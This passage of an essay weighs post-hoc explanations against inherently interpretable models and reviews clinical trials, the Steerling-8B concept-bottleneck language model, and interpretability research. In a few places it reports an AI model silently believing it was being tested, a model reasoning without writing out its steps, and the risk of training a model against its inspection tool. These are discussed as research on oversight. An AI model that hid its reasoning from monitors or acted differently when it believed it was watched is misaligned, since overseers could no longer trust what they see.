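Most popular methods fail this test when the class of possible models is broad. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. If all she knows is that the score is some differentiable function, she can't tell whether she would have qualified with $900 or $1,100 less. Gradients, which give the slope of the score at a single point, have the same problem, and so does SHAP when the model may be a decision tree of any depth.

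The explanation becomes informative if the developer also guarantees something about the model. Suppose the applicant would score 0.02 above the threshold with $1,000 less debt, and the developer guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.0001 per dollar of debt. She then knows that she would also qualify with any debt within $200 of that reduced amount. The developer could instead certify that the explanation holds across a whole region rather than only at one point.

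Günther and colleagues go too far in calling explanations without such assurances "meaningless". The applicant has still learned that one particular change would have worked, which might be all she wanted. Their theorems also cover erratic functions that no lender would deploy. But somebody has to show that the lender's model isn't one of them, and a lender that can guarantee its score behaves smoothly is already partway to the constrained models Rudin wants.

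The lender may also prefer an uninformative explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases where the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing from cases where they don't. A company selling skin cancer detection software wants the doctor to understand it, but a bank does not want to help a rejected applicant challenge its decision. Different methods give different explanations of the same decision, with no ground truth to settle which is right, so the bank can, without lying, choose the one that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give companies this discretion should forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

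### The defence

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations, but they think critics are wrong to ask for a replica of the network. In their view, a doctor needs a rough idea of how the network would respond to a different patient, a sense of when to overrule it, and something to tell the patient she is treating.

Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. Wang and Yin measured people's predictions rather than their feelings, so the common objection that explanations produce only a feeling of understanding doesn't refute their result. Nor does a study, which Hatherley and colleagues themselves report, in which empty "placebo" explanations won about as much trust as real ones. Günther and colleagues offer a better objection, that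 being able to predict a model's behaviour in the cases you have seen doesn't guarantee you can predict the next one unless the model is reasonably well behaved.

On justification, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining the explanation with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. They also give a good counterexample to their own view, in which a manager rejects an upgrade and blames the budget when he is actually worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the upgrade, but he will still say no if someone finds the money. Similarly, an applicant who pays off her debts because of an unfaithful explanation could still be refused.

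Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares explanations to the idealised models of science. Physicists learn much from models that ignore friction, so an explanation might teach us something without being strictly true. His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of their neural networks drew attention to fat cells close to the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the association held up in a statistical test that controlled for age, sex and body mass index.

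This is a good use of a post-hoc explanation, but the explanation only had to suggest a hypothesis. The tissue measurements tested that hypothesis and would have shown if it was wrong. A defendant or a loan applicant usually has no similar way to check an explanation. Oh limits his argument to scientific discovery with models that researchers can access, so he and Rudin disagree less than his title suggests.

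Oh also argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplification. It approximates the world just as an explanation approximates a black box, so accepting one and not the other needs a reason. One answer is that the interpretable model makes the decision itself, so its user has to worry about whether the model fits the world. The user of an explained black box has to worry about whether the black box fits the world and also whether the explanation fits the black box.

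Hatherley and colleagues, following Zerilli and colleagues (2019), also raise the charge of a double standard, pointing out that we rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often can't describe the process behind their own judgements. Bordt and colleagues partly answer this charge by arguing that we trust an expert's explanations because we can question her and have others check what she tells us, and because she loses credibility over time if she misleads us. A bank's one-off automated letter lacks these safeguards. Rudin could reply more simply that a lender can often replace its model with one whose reasoning is legible, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain.

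Perhaps the most serious alternative is to set explanations aside and test whether the system works. Oh draws on the philosopher Juan Durán, who holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability would include sound engineering, expert assessment and acceptance by the relevant scientists. Bordt and colleagues are sympathetic to part of this, since they think auditors would often do better to test decisions directly than explanations.

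But the doctor can't tell from a good average whether this patient is one of the exceptions. Tests can also miss a model's flaws. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could score well as long as the test images came from the same hospitals. Reliability is also no reason to prefer a black box, because one can test an interpretable model just as thoroughly.

### What happens when people use explanations

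Recent reviews find mixed results on whether explanations help the people who use them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations. Methods that highlight parts of an image tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the system more clearly than their decisions. Explanations that used similar examples or medical concepts looked more promising, though the reviewers call the evidence as a whole "methodologically fragile". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review, also found both good and bad effects from explanations and displays of uncertainty.

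The most recent trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested written reasoning. It gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the argument were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

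Some of that gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. But when they kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the radiologists scored 94% with the step-by-step reasoning and 90% without it, and the difference was not significant. That comparison isolates the effect of the format better, but it excludes the cases where the advice mattered most.

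One study found a somewhat better result for heat maps. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heat map. Hatherley and colleagues cite this study for a gain of 4.7 points. The figure is correct, but it refers to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on images with lesions and images without them.

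Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions, so the heat maps did not help radiologists find more of them. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 clear images. This is a benefit because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. But the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, and the radiologists with heat maps reached 83.8%, so the explanations mostly brought them up to the AI's level.

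Heat maps made the radiologists less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues write that the maps made them more likely to do so, but that happened in a parallel experiment with 48 factory workers at Siemens, who inspected circuit boards.

| Participants and type of explanation | Followed correct advice: without → with explanation | Followed wrong advice: without → with explanation |
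|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heat maps (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% |
| Radiologists, heat maps (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% |
| Radiologists, step-by-step argument (Spitzer and colleagues) | 90.1% → 90.8% | 30.6% → 30.4% |

(The last row covers cases where the diagnosis and the accompanying text were both right or both wrong.)

If explanations helped people to judge the advice, the left-hand numbers should rise and the right-hand ones should fall. Only the factory workers clearly show this pattern. A missing component on a circuit board is easy to see once a heat map points to it, whereas a faint shadow on a lung may stay ambiguous. The radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped overall because it was usually right. The rise in the right-hand column is weak evidence of harm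 because the published accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five mistakes on the 50 X-rays.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is badly wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. This last difference, of about two points, was well within the range of chance.

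The explanations in this trial were not obviously unfaithful, and they showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but clinicians still followed it. This is a problem for people who want to make black boxes safe by explaining them, and it should worry Rudin a little too. None of these three trials included an interpretable model, and a busy doctor might overlook an irrelevant variable in a short formula just as easily as in a heat map. The engineers who caught the bad variable in Rudin's manhole model were examining the model itself, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

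## Can large language models be built so that people understand them?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting a missing word or part of a word, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In August 2026 Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable". Her reason is that nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Limiting a credit-scoring model to a few terms makes sense, but nobody has an equivalent limit for a program that is supposed to discuss any subject.

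### Which parts of her argument carry over

Rudin's case for simple models depends on the data being noisy, and her examples are loans, criminal risk and health care. It isn't clear that her case holds for language. Text is noisy too, because many words could come next. But a lender may have ten thousand past applications, while developers train language models on trillions of words, which is enough to reveal small differences between models. Much of what a language model has to get right, such as French grammar or the capital of Mali, isn't a matter of chance. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce a decent paragraph, so the Rashomon set may not contain one.

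The worry about unfaithful explanations does apply to language models, and it is perhaps worse for them because they can write their own explanations. A model asked why it recommended refusing a loan will produce a fluent paragraph, but ordinary training does nothing to make that paragraph match the computation behind the recommendation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

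Rudin's whole argument applies when someone uses a language model for a narrow task. A loan application consists of a couple of dozen meaningful variables, and a small points system may predict default just as well as a chatbot that is given each application and asked for a decision. If the file includes letters or interview notes, the language model could pull out a few facts for a clerk to check, and the points system could still make the decision.

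### Steerling-8B

The fullest attempt at a language model that is interpretable by design is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promised that users could trace any word the model generates to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the full account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), but they promise less about training data. They look up passages similar to the output and don't claim that those passages caused it.

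They first built a library of concepts. A language model from the company Mistral tagged 44 million short passages with phrases for their topic, tone and purpose. An algorithm grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and the Mistral model named the groups. After dropping incoherent groups and merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,700 concepts. In a blind test on 34 of them, people rated the library's names slightly above names that other people had written. The team then trained a smaller program to label the whole training corpus. Its labels are rougher, averaging 2.94 when the Mistral model scored their relevance from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

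The last layer of an ordinary language model calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary from a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues put a concept bottleneck just before that layer. It rewrites the hidden state as a sum of the labelled concepts, about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own during training, and a residual containing whatever is left over. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so every word's score splits exactly into contributions from these parts.

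Suppose, to invent an example, that the model has to continue "The striker scored a late". Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, and a fixed pull towards or away from each word. Multiplying the two gives its contribution to the score of "goal":

| Part | Activation | Pull towards "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches (labelled) | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Industrial disputes (labelled) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
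| All unlabelled concepts | | | +2.0 |
| Residual | | | +0.4 |
| Score | | | 4.0 |

If a user switches off the football concept and leaves everything else alone, the score falls by exactly 1.8, to 2.2.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if its training secures five conditions:

- **Nativeness.** The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output.
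- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes a concept or removes a word.
- **Validity.** The model has met such changes in training. Steerling learns by filling in blanks, so blanking out a word of the prompt is a fair test of how much that word mattered. Most language models never see a blank.
- **Interpretation.** Each concept's description is accurate.
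- **Coverage.** The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

This is the kind of definition that Rudin finds missing, but Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The concept module holds only 4% of the parameters. An ordinary neural network sets how active each concept is, so a user can see that the concept of football raised the score of "goal" but not how the network recognised football. Rudin's prototype networks for birds have a similar limitation.

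*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires that the concepts a person understands fully determine the output, and that the model combine them in a way the person can work through. Steerling meets neither requirement. Its unlabelled concepts can change the answer while the labelled ones stay the same, and a single prediction can draw on 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built to their standard match equivalent opaque ones. If that holds for very large models, it would answer much of Rudin's argument.

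### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept bottleneck. They report that the concepts worsen performance by a small amount that stays constant as models grow, across three orders of magnitude of compute. But the training runs they list for this comparison span only a factor of about 50, from 6 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Steerling took 7.6 × 10^22, roughly 250 times the largest of them. A formula fitted to the small models predicted Steerling's error fairly well (2.61 against an actual 2.72), so the extrapolation is not unreasonable. But they did not compare the full-size Steerling with an otherwise identical model without the concepts, only with other developers' models.

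Those other models used 2 to 16 times more compute. The scores below are average percentages on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, first for the base models and then for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
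| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model performs about 10% below the average of its peers. The instruction-trained version, which people would talk to, is about a quarter below. Lack of compute may explain much of this, but the team also admits to training mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as using too little mathematics and code.

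These peers date from 2023 to early 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. Steerling gets about half of a standard set of primary-school word problems right, while the best models of December 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Steerling is also small. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* examines models with up to trillions of parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Steerling has. So Steerling is decent evidence that a concept bottleneck needn't ruin a small language model, but not strong evidence about how much one would weaken a frontier model.

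Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 88% of the score in the base model and 89% in the instruction-trained one, measured by the size of the contributions. But this figure pools labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it could be just as high if the labelled ones contributed almost nothing. In the football example, the module accounts for 3.6 of the 4.0 points (90%), while the labelled concepts account for only 1.6 (40%).

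### Do the labels mean what they say?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, accused Guide Labs of using "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it, which may teach the model to satisfy the tool. The poster worried that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions.

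The concepts are part of the computation, so changing one changes the output by a known amount. But this doesn't show that the concept activations are meaningful. Madsen and colleagues define the residual as the hidden state minus the two concept parts, so adding all three together always returns the original hidden state. Even if the concept activations were nonsense, the residual would make up the difference.

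A better reply is that the model mostly works without the residual. During training the team randomly suppressed it, which pushed the network to predict from concepts, and Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual still seems useful, though. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller test model with no residual and tested it on HellaSwag, which involves picking the sensible ending to a passage. Its score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

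Steering experiments, in which the user pushes the model towards a chosen concept, also count against the charge that the concepts have no effect on the output. At first, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the researchers pushed. To make the concepts work reliably as controls, the team added further training, including practice at responding to such pushes, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

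A concept can affect the output and still have a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If an employer used such a model to screen job applications, the network might activate "sports" at 0.9 for men who mention a team and at 0.7 for women who do. The explanation would correctly show how many points "sports" had added, but the employer would not know that men had received some of those points for being male.

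Researchers call this leakage, and it has been a problem in concept bottlenecks for years. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes how such models can become accurate by using accidental correlations in the activations instead of the concepts' meanings. Steerling's training penalizes overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but the measured overlap nearly doubled when the team trained the model to follow instructions. The overlap measure wouldn't catch gender hidden inside "sports" anyway. The check on whether a concept favours suitable words would miss it too, because "sports" could favour "league" and "coach" and still leak information about gender.

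Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defends some leakage, arguing that a list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, so a model often needs extra information to be accurate and to respond properly when people correct its concepts. This seems right for a general-purpose language model, whose designers can't list every concept in advance. But the job applicant still needs to know whether the extra information was her gender.

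OpenAI used a method that needs no labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models with nearly all the connections between neurons set to zero. Each neuron has so few connections that a researcher can follow a simple behaviour from one neuron to the next. For example, the team traced how a model closes a quotation in computer code. The model detects the opening mark, registers whether it is single or double, and copies the right type to the end.

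Gao and colleagues' sparse models expose more of the calculation than Steerling does, but they are much smaller. The researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. They also found that, at a given size, sparser models were easier to understand but less capable, although larger models achieved a better combination of the two. So the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth for tables of data does appear in these language models.

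### Studying a model after training

Most researchers who want to understand large language models try to work out the internal computations of models that have already been trained, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team long hoped to break a model down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to catch misbehaviour in current models and find its causes. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,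 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, gives the usual explanation for why a complete account is so hard, which is superposition. A space with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Language models use this room to store far more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Forcing each direction to stand for one concept would lose most of that capacity. Yang therefore wants several readable checkpoints inside an otherwise opaque model, and thinks a single concept layer shows too little of a many-step calculation.

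Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. He now believes people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, large models may be less opaque than Rudin or Yang supposes. But even after learning what each neuron responds to, researchers would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

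Yang classes mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc explanation, and it is done after training. But it avoids Rudin's main complaint about surrogate models, which is that they can match the black box's outputs while using different variables. A researcher who switches off a neuron to see whether the answer changes is testing a claim about the model itself.

Rudin's criticism of explained black boxes applies better to tools that train a second model to describe the first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool from Anthropic. One network turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the snapshot accurately but does not explicitly reward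 faithful descriptions. The descriptions can still be useful. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which the researchers confirmed by independent methods.

A monitor can be useful even if its explanations are incomplete, since one true alarm may be enough to start an investigation. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because the monitor may have missed the part that mattered.

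### Checking the work instead

Rudin accepts black boxes when a person can verify their output, and some of the most impressive work by language models can be verified. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

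Nobody needs to know how Claude found these proofs, because a separate program checks each step and rejects any proof with an error, whether accidental or deliberate. People still have to read what each proof establishes. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of bugs, and only a person can decide whether this guarantee is the one users need.

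Most high-stakes decisions about people have no such check. A lender who approves a loan may wait two years to find out whether it was a mistake, and one who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A judge who denies bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released, and a doctor cannot see how her patient would have done on the other treatment. Checking also does little good when a language model acts by itself, such as by sending money or deleting files, if the harm is done before anyone looks.
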